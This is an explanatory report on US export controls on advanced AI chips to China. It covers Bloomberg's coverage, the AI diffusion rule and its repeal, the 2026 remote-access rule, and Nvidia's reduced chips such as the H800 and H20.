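# Bloomberg's reporting on US AI chip export controls and Nvidia's sales to China

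## Bloomberg's chip reporting and the case for controlling chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers link together by the thousand to train and run AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these GPUs. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the restrictions. Bloomberg News has covered them closely, and has often reported a rule, a license or a negotiation before the government announced it.

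### The reporters and their sources

Mackenzie Hawkins is one of Bloomberg's lead reporters on chip controls. Fortune, which republishes Bloomberg's work, has a page of stories Hawkins wrote with Jenny Leonard, Stephanie Lai, Cagan Koc, Ian King and others. They run from the Biden administration's decision to revoke the licenses that let Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, buy Intel and Qualcomm chips, to Nvidia's hopes of selling its newer Blackwell chips in China. Bloomberg's reporting on the subject predates these stories. In August 2023, King and Debby Wu reported a trade group's warning that Huawei was building a secret network for making chips. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, cites that story as evidence.

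Many of the headlines describe policies that officials have not yet settled, using verbs such as "mulls", "seeks" or "preps". In *Trump team seeks to toughen Biden's chip controls over China*, Hawkins, Koc and Leonard (2025) reported in February 2025 that Trump officials had met Japanese and Dutch counterparts to discuss restricting engineers from Tokyo Electron and ASML, two makers of chipmaking machines. Such stories usually rely on unnamed people who know about a draft or a private meeting, along with comments from the companies and agencies. They can be accurate when published even if the rules they describe never appear. Plans can also be narrowed before they become rules. Another headline on the Fortune page describes the government preparing curbs "that stop short of early proposals".

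### Restrictions that arrive by letter

In May 2025 the public learned of a restriction on chip-design software almost entirely from the press and the companies. Engineers cannot design a modern chip without this software, known as electronic design automation (EDA), and its leading makers are Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA. According to Reuters' *Trump tells US chip design software makers to halt China sales* (2025), the Financial Times was the first to report, on Wednesday, May 28, that the Commerce Department had told the three companies to stop supplying Chinese customers. Bloomberg published its own account by early Thursday. Bloomberg Law's *US Tightens China Chip Curbs by Targeting Design Software* (2025) cited people who asked for anonymity because the policy was not yet public. They said that BIS had sent letters to some of the leading providers the previous Friday and that the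 government was considering a broader announcement. The department told Bloomberg it was "reviewing exports of strategic significance to China", a reply repeated in TechRepublic's *Trump Administration Orders US Chip Design Software Firms to Stop Sales*.

Synopsys had not yet received a letter, as its chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, said in InnovationAus' *US curbs chip design software and other shipments to China*, on a day when the company's shares had lost almost 10 percent. His denial did not contradict Bloomberg's first report, which had said only that "some" providers had received letters. When the letter came on Thursday, Synopsys (2025) announced it and suspended the company's financial guidance, so Bloomberg's next story, Bloomberg Law's *Synopsys Suspends Guidance After US Notice on Export Curbs* (2025), could rely on a named company's statement. Five weeks later, on July 2, Synopsys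 (2025) disclosed that BIS had rescinded the restriction with immediate effect in a second private letter.

The Congressional Research Service described this episode for Congress in September 2025. It cited the Synopsys press release and a Reuters story for the restriction, and the Wall Street Journal for the reversal. It had no government document to cite in either case, which is the main reason to treat press coverage of chip controls as a historical record as well as news.

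The practice predates the second Trump administration. In August 2022, two months before the first public rule, Biden officials privately told Nvidia that it now needed a license to sell its two best AI chips to China, according to The Wire China's 2025 history of the controls, which drew on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. Nvidia disclosed that requirement itself in a filing. Listed companies have to tell investors about a large loss of sales, so they sometimes disclose such news before reporters do.

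Readers cannot question anonymous sources, and in this case even a well-placed official might have known only part of the policy. The Wire China found that the administration had drafted the design-software controls without BIS staff. Early accounts differed on what the controls required. Bloomberg's sources described an order to halt shipments, while two sources in a Reuters story, which Nenni reposted on the chip forum SemiWiki, said that companies could apply for licenses and that the department would review each request case by case.

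### Licenses, the Entity List and the rules of 2022 and 2023

An export license is the government's permission to ship a controlled item to a particular buyer or country. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its merits. Under a presumption of denial, they start from refusal and the applicant has to persuade them otherwise. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS clarified in October 2023 that it can still consider and approve individual cases under a presumption of denial. An administration can therefore loosen the controls a good deal without rewriting them, by approving more applications.

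BIS can aim a control at an item, a country or a named organization. It names organizations on the Entity List, a register of foreign companies and people whose activities it judges contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or likely to become so. Suppliers need a license to sell them controlled goods, which BIS may grant. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, while both were listed. The list also covers only the subsidiaries it names. Huawei sold its Honor business in late 2020, BIS never added Honor to the list, and Honor resumed buying American technology.

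The controls also cover goods that never enter the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in the US but has them made in Taiwan. Huawei's suppliers at first argued that goods which had not left the US were not US exports. In 2020 the first Trump administration responded by expanding the foreign direct product rule, under which the US claims authority over a product made anywhere if its makers used American technology or equipment.

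On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration combined these tools. BIS restricted exports of high-performance AI chips and advanced chipmaking machines to all of China, not just to listed companies, and set a presumption of denial for license applications. Nvidia responded with modified chips that fell just below the limits. In October 2023, BIS changed its measure of performance to cover those chips and extended the license requirement to the overseas facilities of companies headquartered in China. The much broader AI diffusion rule followed in January 2025 and sorted the world into three tiers of access. The Trump administration dropped it that May.

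US officials have disagreed about what the chip controls are for. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, later called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand". Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's AI plan, told The Wire China that the military rationale was a story Washington told itself and that the real contest was commercial.

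### The argument for governing AI through chips

The idea of using chips as leverage came from a small group of analysts. Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, co-wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten control over the flow of chips and chipmaking machines to China. By 2021 all three were in the Biden administration. The fullest public statement of the reasoning came later, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), by nineteen researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and other institutes. They call computing power "compute", and controlling it to steer AI development "compute governance".

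Their first premise is that more compute yields more capable models. The compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010, growing by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. Chips got cheaper for a given performance much more slowly, doubling every two years or so, and developers made up the difference by buying more of them. They had a reason to. Researchers have found that a model's error on its training task, the loss *L*, falls roughly as a power of the compute *C*:

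*L* ∝ *C*^(−*b*), with *b* a positive constant.

Each doubling of compute cuts the loss by the same percentage, so progress is steady, but each step takes twice as much compute as the last. This relation predicts the loss better than it predicts when a model will acquire a particular skill, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge.

The second premise is that a government can control compute, but mostly not the other two technical ingredients, data and algorithms. The paper gives four reasons.

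- **Detectability.** A cluster for training a leading model holds tens of thousands of chips and draws dozens of megawatts, in buildings the size of several football fields. Outsiders can find such places. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to estimate that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia had up to 286 megawatts of capacity for AI. What the images cannot reveal is which models the owner is training inside.
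- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can keep others off it, and two users cannot have the same processing time. A published algorithm is different, because anyone can copy it at almost no cost. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method and failed.
- **Quantifiability.** Officials can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections, and so can write a numerical limit into a rule. They have no comparable unit for talent.
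- **Supply chain concentration.** When the paper appeared, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data center GPUs. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depended on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, could build. New suppliers would need many years and billions of dollars to enter.

Together, the premises imply that a state with influence over those few suppliers can see who is able to train the largest models, and can limit who does.

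This argument concerns the capacity to control chips and does not settle whether the United States should use that capacity to deny chips to China. Sastry and colleagues do not say that it should. They discuss other uses, such as a registry of chips or a duty on cloud companies to report large training runs, and they record doubts about the export controls: that Washington had acted too early, enforced the controls badly, and given China a reason to build its own industry. Excludability also has an important limit under export rules, because a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet without importing any.

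### Efficiency, Huawei and lost sales

If algorithms keep improving, developers can reach a given level of performance with fewer chips, and limits on chips become less effective. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, became the standard example. Its V3 model of December 2024 scored 94.1 on a composite benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.5. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), DeepSeek's next model, R1, came out 130 days after the first closed model with the same score.

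DeepSeek still relied on the H800, one of the chips that Nvidia had adjusted to comply with the 2022 limits and that BIS banned a year later, so its success was partly due to a gap in the first rule. Anyone can also adopt its efficient methods. A rival with ten times the chips can apply them at ten times the scale and run more experiments to find new ones.

This seems a good reply if the aim is to preserve a lead, but a much weaker one if the aim is to keep a dangerous ability out of reach, because the compute needed for any fixed ability keeps falling. Anyone can download the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. American labs had stronger models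 by then, but that doesn't protect someone running an unpatched browser.

One objection to export controls is that they give Huawei a protected home market and a reason to develop chips faster. Defenders answer that China was already hurrying, since its government adopted a plan for a complete domestic semiconductor industry in 2014, eight years before the October rule. They can also point out that Huawei trails Nvidia in both the performance of each chip and the number of chips it makes. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the two to get a total output of roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but still not catch up. The campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the compute of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Bogaart and colleagues estimate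 that 72 percent of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China.

Those numbers support the controls on chipmaking equipment more than the controls on chips. According to Somala and Bye, Huawei is held back because export controls constrain its main ways of scaling up, and the relevant controls are those on manufacturing equipment and components. Refusing to sell finished Nvidia chips doesn't slow Huawei's factories, and it probably steers customers to Huawei. The case for withholding chips therefore depends on the equipment controls staying tight, which in turn depends on the Dutch and Japanese governments. Both agreed to those controls reluctantly and accepted less than Washington wanted.

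Nvidia's complaint is about money and influence. Its revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, but China's share of its total revenue fell from 21 percent to 13. A spokesperson told The Wire China that the Biden controls had cost the public billions of dollars in tax revenue and "enriched Huawei". Michael Horowitz, a former defense official who worked on the diffusion rule, described the dilemma more neutrally, saying that putting more American chips in circulation means more will leak to China, while restricting them further leaves more room for Chinese suppliers.

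The loss is real but easy to overstate. In early 2024 companies with multibillion-dollar budgets were waiting months or years for large orders of chips, and while such a queue lasts, Nvidia can sell to other buyers the chips it may not sell in China. The claim about influence assumes that Chinese firms would keep depending on Nvidia if Washington let them. There is reason to doubt this, because Beijing restricts foreign companies' access to its market as its own companies improve, according to the Congressional Research Service. Liza Tobin, who handled China policy on the National Security Council under Trump and Biden, thinks sales in the meantime help China get through its present shortage until it can rely on its own chips. Horowitz's worry is stronger for third countries, where Beijing cannot reserve the market for Huawei and buyers whom Washington turns away may look to Chinese suppliers.

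### What the gap between models can and cannot show

The obvious test is how far behind Chinese AI is. Most estimates compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which a company offers only through its own service. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so people use this comparison as a proxy for the gap between the two countries.

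Raschka measures how far open-weight models lag by finding when a public closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models, a result that Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. The private figure may be more accurate because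 developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the Chinese lag could reach nine months.

Even a single measure gives different results depending on the dates used. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, or 53 days behind counting from October 24, when it became available as a service. The figure of 93 days is larger only because a month had passed without a better open model.

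The comparison also mixes up nationality and openness. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, nearly twice as far as Kimi, even though Amazon is under no export controls. Kimi's 93-day lag therefore isn't necessarily an effect of the controls. Closed labs may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true lag is longer than any public index can measure.

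Even an exact measure of the gap would not show whether the controls worked, because nobody has observed what the gap would have been without them. A three-month gap could mean that the controls failed, but it could equally mean that Chinese labs would otherwise be level or ahead, or that the controls were well designed but circumvented. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, names three ways around them: smuggling Nvidia chips into China (the allegation in the Megaspeed case), renting Nvidia chips in data centers just outside China, and using the outputs of American models to train Chinese ones. The rented capacity alone is large. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that draws on the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign clouds at the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, rising to 2.8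 million by the end of 2027.

The third leak is distillation, and how much it contributed is disputed. American labs and security agencies have accused Chinese developers of it. Moonshot says the jump in quality of its earlier K3 model came from original work on the model's architecture. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, adds that K3.1 Pro improved again after the American labs had strengthened their defenses against copying. This is some evidence that Chinese models are not merely copies, but a single release cannot show how much a developer had learned from American outputs before then.

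A benchmark gap also leaves out most of what chips are used for, because companies use more compute to run models than to train them. Controls could therefore severely limit a country's use of AI while barely changing the index. A country with a tenth of the world's new computing capacity might produce a model three months behind the best but be unable to offer it to as many users, or run as many copies of it at once, as its rivals can.

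Separating these explanations requires knowing how many chips Chinese developers have used, which kinds, and whether they bought, rented or smuggled them. Little of that is public. As of September 2025, BIS had not published its annual report on trade with China since 2022.

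## The AI diffusion rule and what replaced it

On January 8, 2025, twelve days before Joe Biden's term ended, Bloomberg reported that his administration would soon extend its chip controls to most of the world. Reuters had reported the plan in December 2024, but *Biden to further limit Nvidia AI chip exports in final push* (Hawkins and Leonard, 2025) supplied most of the detail. Five days later, BIS announced what became known as the AI diffusion rule.

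Bloomberg's unnamed sources described three tiers of countries, with 18 allies in the first and a ceiling of about 50,000 GPUs for each country in the second, and percentage limits on where approved companies could build. These details match the official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Bloomberg reported that the rule could come "as soon as Friday", and it came the following Monday. The story left out an exemption for small orders, a way for governments to double their country's ceiling, and a four-month delay before anyone had to comply. All three softened the rule, so Bloomberg's readers would have thought it somewhat stricter than it was.

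### Three groups of countries

The top tier consisted of the United States and Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. A company based in one of these places could generally buy the best chips there without a license. It first had to certify, among other things, that it would not rent companies from outside the group enough computing power to train a leading model. The exception depended on the location of both the chips and the parent company, so a company from elsewhere did not qualify by opening an office in Paris.

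The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which the regulations call Country Group D:5. Perkins Coie, a law firm, lists 22 of them, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS did not change the strict rules on selling chips to this group. Although the rule was largely about China, nearly all of its new restrictions applied to other countries.

Every other country was in the middle tier. Ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier. The other 17, including Poland, were in the middle, as were India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland. To choose the top tier, BIS asked whether a government had measures to prevent diversion (the transfer of chips to unauthorized buyers or countries). It also applied a much vaguer test, which was whether the country's firms would use advanced AI in ways that served interests shared with the United States.

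### The limits on chips

BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP) rather than numbers of chips. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. A country's cap for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP. Dividing that by the 50,000 GPUs in the government's conversion gives 15,800 TPP per chip, about the rating of one Nvidia H100. The other limits, converted the same way, agree with the figures the White House published with the rule.

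| Limit for the middle tier | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap with a government agreement | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Approved national company, in each country, by 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The cap measured processing power, so a chip twice as fast counted twice as much toward it. A country that waited for the next generation of chips would have received fewer of them under the same limit.

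BIS would presume approval for license applications until a country reached its cap, and refuse them after that. Orders small enough to be exempt did not count toward the cap. The White House said the overwhelming majority of orders qualified for the exemption, many of them from universities and hospitals. It was counting orders rather than chips, and one order for a large data center can include more chips than hundreds of small orders.

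The exemption depended on each buyer certifying that it was under the annual limit, so a smuggler with twenty shell companies could in principle have ordered 34,000 chips. BIS tried to limit such evasion by excluding sales through distributors and requiring sellers to report any shipment above 3.2 million TPP, about 200 chips.

Companies could avoid the country cap by becoming validated end users (VEUs), which required meeting American security conditions in advance. A company from any country outside the bottom tier could apply for national VEU status, one host country at a time. Its allowance started at the equivalent of 40,000 H100s in early 2025 and rose to 320,000 in 2027. BIS set this schedule to keep such companies about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

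These allowances were separate from the country cap, and several approved companies could operate in the same country. Three of them could together have installed 960,000 H100s by 2027 in a country with a nominal cap of 50,000. The cap therefore mainly pressured buyers to seek approval, which BIS wrote that it was meant to encourage.

Companies from the top tier could apply for universal status, a single approval to build almost anywhere outside the bottom tier. Its limits were set as shares of a company's total AI computing power.

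- It has to keep at least 500,000 in the United States.
- It may place at most 250,000 outside the top tier.
- It may place at most 70,000 in any one middle-tier country.

To use its full 250,000, the company would have to build in at least four middle-tier countries. The limit in each country was 7 percent of the company's total across all its data centers, so it could exceed 70,000 in Malaysia only by also expanding elsewhere. This limit constrained some companies. *Trump to rescind global chip curbs, prep new AI restrictions* (Lai and Hawkins, May 2025) reported that Oracle was planning an expansion in Malaysia that would have far exceeded it.

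### The limits on model weights

The rule also created an export control on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Companies from top-tier countries could store such weights in any country outside the bottom tier if they met security conditions. For anyone else, BIS would apply a presumption of denial. The control also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

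BIS was stricter about model weights than about chips because weights, unlike chips, are easy to copy. A single theft of weights could give a terrorist group permanent use of the model.

Open-weight models were exempt. BIS knew of none trained above the threshold and judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. The rule also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open model, on the reasoning that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models whenever open models improved. With the best open models now a few months behind the best public closed ones, it would cover little beyond the most recent releases.

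### The rationale and the objections

Earlier controls were based on the view that even a small number of advanced chips could help the Chinese military. The diffusion rule addressed large clusters of chips in any country. BIS argued that every export of advanced models, or of the means to make them, carries some risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is trustworthy and in an allied country. It cited "credible open-source reporting" that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without restrictions. With a worldwide license requirement, the government would at least know where the chips were going.

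A cap is a poor way to prevent smuggling, because smugglers could still divert all 50,000 chips from a country limited to that number. It makes more sense as a way to control where companies train the largest models. Hawkins and Leonard's sources said the broader goal was for the United States and its allies always to have more computing power than everyone else. The White House spoke of "keeping frontier training at home". The requirement that American companies keep half their capacity in the United States only makes sense for this purpose, since a Microsoft data center in Germany poses little smuggling risk.

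There was also a diplomatic aim. American chips were far better than Chinese ones at AI tasks, and countries had indicated they would accept conditions to get them. The leading Republican and Democrat on the House committee on China wrote that this was a chance to pry countries and companies "out of Beijing's orbit". This applies the compute-governance argument to relations with other countries, since a state that influences the supply of chips can ask for something in exchange for them.

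Nvidia replied that the rule "would not reduce the risk of misuse" and would threaten economic growth and American leadership. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, said that a change this large should not be rushed out during a presidential transition without meaningful input from industry. The White House said it had spent ten months consulting companies, members of Congress and foreign partners, and BIS invited comments until the compliance date of May 15. This only partly answers the association's objection, because BIS issued an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the agency has read the comments, and began counting shipments against the caps immediately.

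Nvidia's more serious objection was that limits on third countries would push them toward China. As a claim about supply, this was fairly weak in early 2025, because Huawei trailed Nvidia so far that a buyer who had reached the cap could not simply have ordered the same capacity from Huawei. The objection would have become stronger as Huawei's output grew, and BIS had not decided what the caps would be after 2027. It was also stronger as a claim about politics, because Poland, a NATO member that had never needed licenses for these chips, now had a cap that neighboring Germany did not.

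### The repeal and the Emirati talks

Large technology companies and foreign governments strongly opposed the rule, and Bloomberg described the lobbying against it in March 2025. On May 7, eight days before companies had to comply, Lai and Hawkins reported that the Trump administration would not enforce the rule and was drafting its own. Their sources were again anonymous, but BIS confirmed the main point on the record, calling the Biden rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising a much simpler one. Nvidia's shares rose 3.1 percent.

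The official announcement followed on May 13. It left the controls on China in place, including the recent ban on Nvidia's H20 chip.

Lai and Hawkins expected the new policy to focus on direct negotiations with countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Both had needed American approval to buy advanced chips since 2023 and still needed it after the diffusion rule was dropped, but they no longer faced the prospect of a fixed cap and had a chance to bargain. The UAE had pledged to invest up to $1.4 trillion in American technology and infrastructure over ten years, which Bloomberg said had helped its case. Bloomberg then reported that officials were discussing a deal to let the country buy more than a million advanced chips.

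A million chips is twenty times the Biden cap, or ten times the doubled one. The comparison exaggerates the change, because approved companies could also have brought in chips outside the cap under the old rule. A few of them building at the maximum could have approached the same total by 2027. The way a country obtained the chips did change. The Biden rule's numbers and conditions were public, while the terms of a bilateral deal could depend on investment or on unrelated trade disputes. Lai and Hawkins pointed out that bilateral deals might also leave companies with dozens of separate policies to follow.

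The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in May 2025 that it would formalize the repeal with a notice in the Federal Register, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule eighteen months later as part of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. Until then, the diffusion rule stayed in the regulations, and exporters relied on BIS's word that it would not enforce the rule.

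The rescission was incomplete. It removed several license exceptions and the control on model weights, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it kept the rule's worldwide claim of authority over foreign-made chips and an exception for companies that make or store chips.

### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

The long interval created a legal problem. Since November 17, 2023, sellers had needed a license to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. In January 2025 the diffusion rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into a different section of the regulations and merged it with the new worldwide license requirement. When BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, it was unclear whether it had also suspended the older requirement.

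The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered on May 31, 2026, more than a year after the announcement. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that the requirement had applied throughout, because it predated the diffusion rule and the non-enforcement policy covered only what that rule had added. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance clarified requirements "that have been in place since 2023". But Wise, Leonard and Young (2026), lawyers at Crowell & Moring, wrote in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* that the guidance closed an ambiguity that the rollback had created. Bloomberg reported that officials disagreed over whether there had been a loophole.

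BIS has the better argument about what it intended. Nobody in the administration suggested in May 2025 that Chinese companies could buy freely through their Malaysian offices, and BIS described the repeal as applying to the diffusion rule's new requirements. But an exporter reading the regulations would have found the restriction on Chinese subsidiaries in the paragraph that BIS had said it would not fully enforce. Under the guidance, genuine data center operators who were otherwise following the rules could also keep using the chips they had "until further notice".

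The ambiguity could have mattered only for sales after May 15, 2025, the diffusion rule's compliance date. That is why the date comes up in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China.

### Five countries and remote access

The guidance did nothing to stop Chinese companies from renting chips in Malaysia and elsewhere. The House had passed a bill introduced by Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, to bring such remote access under the export controls. On November 16, 2026, before the Senate acted on the bill, BIS announced the rule that rescinded the diffusion rule and introduced two main controls.

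The first requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller files regular reports. Lai and Hawkins had reported in May 2025 that officials intended to impose curbs on Malaysia and Thailand. Their report was right about both countries, but the requirement came a year and a half later.

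The second control covers remote access and applies worldwide. Sellers now need a license if they know the chips are going to a data center that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another D:5 country. At 15,800 TPP per chip, that is about 760 H100s, fewer than half the number the Biden rule let a middle-tier buyer import each year without a license. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among sites, because BIS adds together data centers that are networked to act as one.

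Export controls apply to the movement of goods and technology, but renting a chip does not move it across a border. BIS therefore attaches the license requirement to the hardware and its intended use. If a data center later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its own license. Morrison Foerster calls some of the agency's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements "significant but contestable", and companies with large Chinese contracts have good reason to challenge them.

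It is hard to predict how much the rule will restrict China. BIS will review the data center licenses case by case, with no presumption of denial, so the rule could become close to a ban or merely a register of Chinese tenants. The license requirement also exempts recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers or videos to social media users. Chinese internet companies run these systems on a huge scale, and the same chips can also train models, so enforcement will depend on operators knowing what their customers are doing.

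American companies are better off than they were under the diffusion rule. Oracle could now ship any number of chips to its own data centers in Malaysia without a license for that destination and without counting them as a share of its worldwide total. It would need a license to rent more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies there.

BIS openly credited the rule's text to the National Security Council and the Treasury Department, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The previous week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said publicly that the Commerce Department was late in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may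 have held back to protect relations with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The design-software controls of 2025 had also bypassed BIS staff, but the agency did not publicize this at the time.

Southeast Asian governments had expected the restrictions. On November 12 Malaysia said it was considering a law to supervise data centers and their use of advanced chips. The next day Bloomberg reported on how tighter American rules would affect the region's AI industry, in a story summarized by the South Korean news site iNews24. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg that the rules would reduce demand for AI computing in existing and new data centers, with Malaysia especially exposed. Data centers already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.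 If they continue without one, BIS threatens them with "future export restrictions", which would matter most to operators that still need to buy American chips.

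## The chips Nvidia designed or licensed for China

Chinese companies have also bought Nvidia chips directly and legally. Until April 2025, they could buy any chip below BIS's published limits without a license, and Nvidia designed several such chips. Since then, sales have depended on what the US and Chinese governments each allowed at the time.

### The A800 and H800

The October 2022 rule covered only chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Developers train a large model by splitting the work among thousands of chips, which must keep sending each other results, so slow connections leave them idle. The limit for these connections was 600 gigabytes per second. *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* (Hetzner, 2023) describes how Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with connections below the limit.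 The Congressional Research Service says Nvidia reduced the speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The reduction was larger for the fastest H100, whose connections Nvidia rates at 900 gigabytes per second.

Nvidia did not have to reduce the chips' computing speed. Engineers can partly compensate for slow links between chips by arranging the work so that less data crosses them, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. Within a year, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that chips below its limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". That rule dropped the link-speed test. Nvidia's shares fell 4.7 percent, but the company told investors it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because demand elsewhere was so strong.

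### Processing power and density

One of the 2023 rule's two measures is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by bit length. BIS later used TPP to set the diffusion rule's caps.

A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. The control entry in the Federal Register (2025) also specifies "dense" calculations, whereas Nvidia's datasheets advertise a figure twice as high that assumes the chip can skip many zeros. For the H100, Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Half of that is 1,979 trillion, which gives a TPP of about 15,800 when multiplied by 8 bits.

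The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor silicon in square millimeters. BIS wanted to stop buyers from combining several smaller chips to match the power of one banned chip. Lowering the TPP limit to 1,600 could have done this, but CSET, the Georgetown center whose analysts had argued for the controls, points out that it would also have covered gaming chips and obsolete data center chips. Old chips need more silicon for the same work, so a density test exempts them. The limits for data center chips going to China were as follows.

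| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | License, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS 25 days before export |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS 25 days before export |

### The H20

Nvidia responded with the H20, a cut-down H100. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. Its 16-bit rate of 148 trillion operations per second gives the same TPP, which is 1.3 percent below the 2,400 threshold.

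The H20's density is 2.9, against 19.4 for the H100, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). Dividing the H100's TPP by its density gives an area of about 816 square millimeters, and dividing the H20's TPP of 2,368 by the same area gives 2.9, so Nvidia had disabled much of the chip without making it smaller. Wccftech estimates that the H20 has 41 percent fewer cores than the H100, but its TPP is 85 percent lower, so Nvidia must have slowed the remaining cores too. With a density below 3.2 and a TPP below 2,400, the H20 needed neither a license nor a notice.

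Small, efficient chips have a harder time passing the density test. A large chip with most of its computing power disabled passes easily, but it uses nearly as much silicon as the full version.

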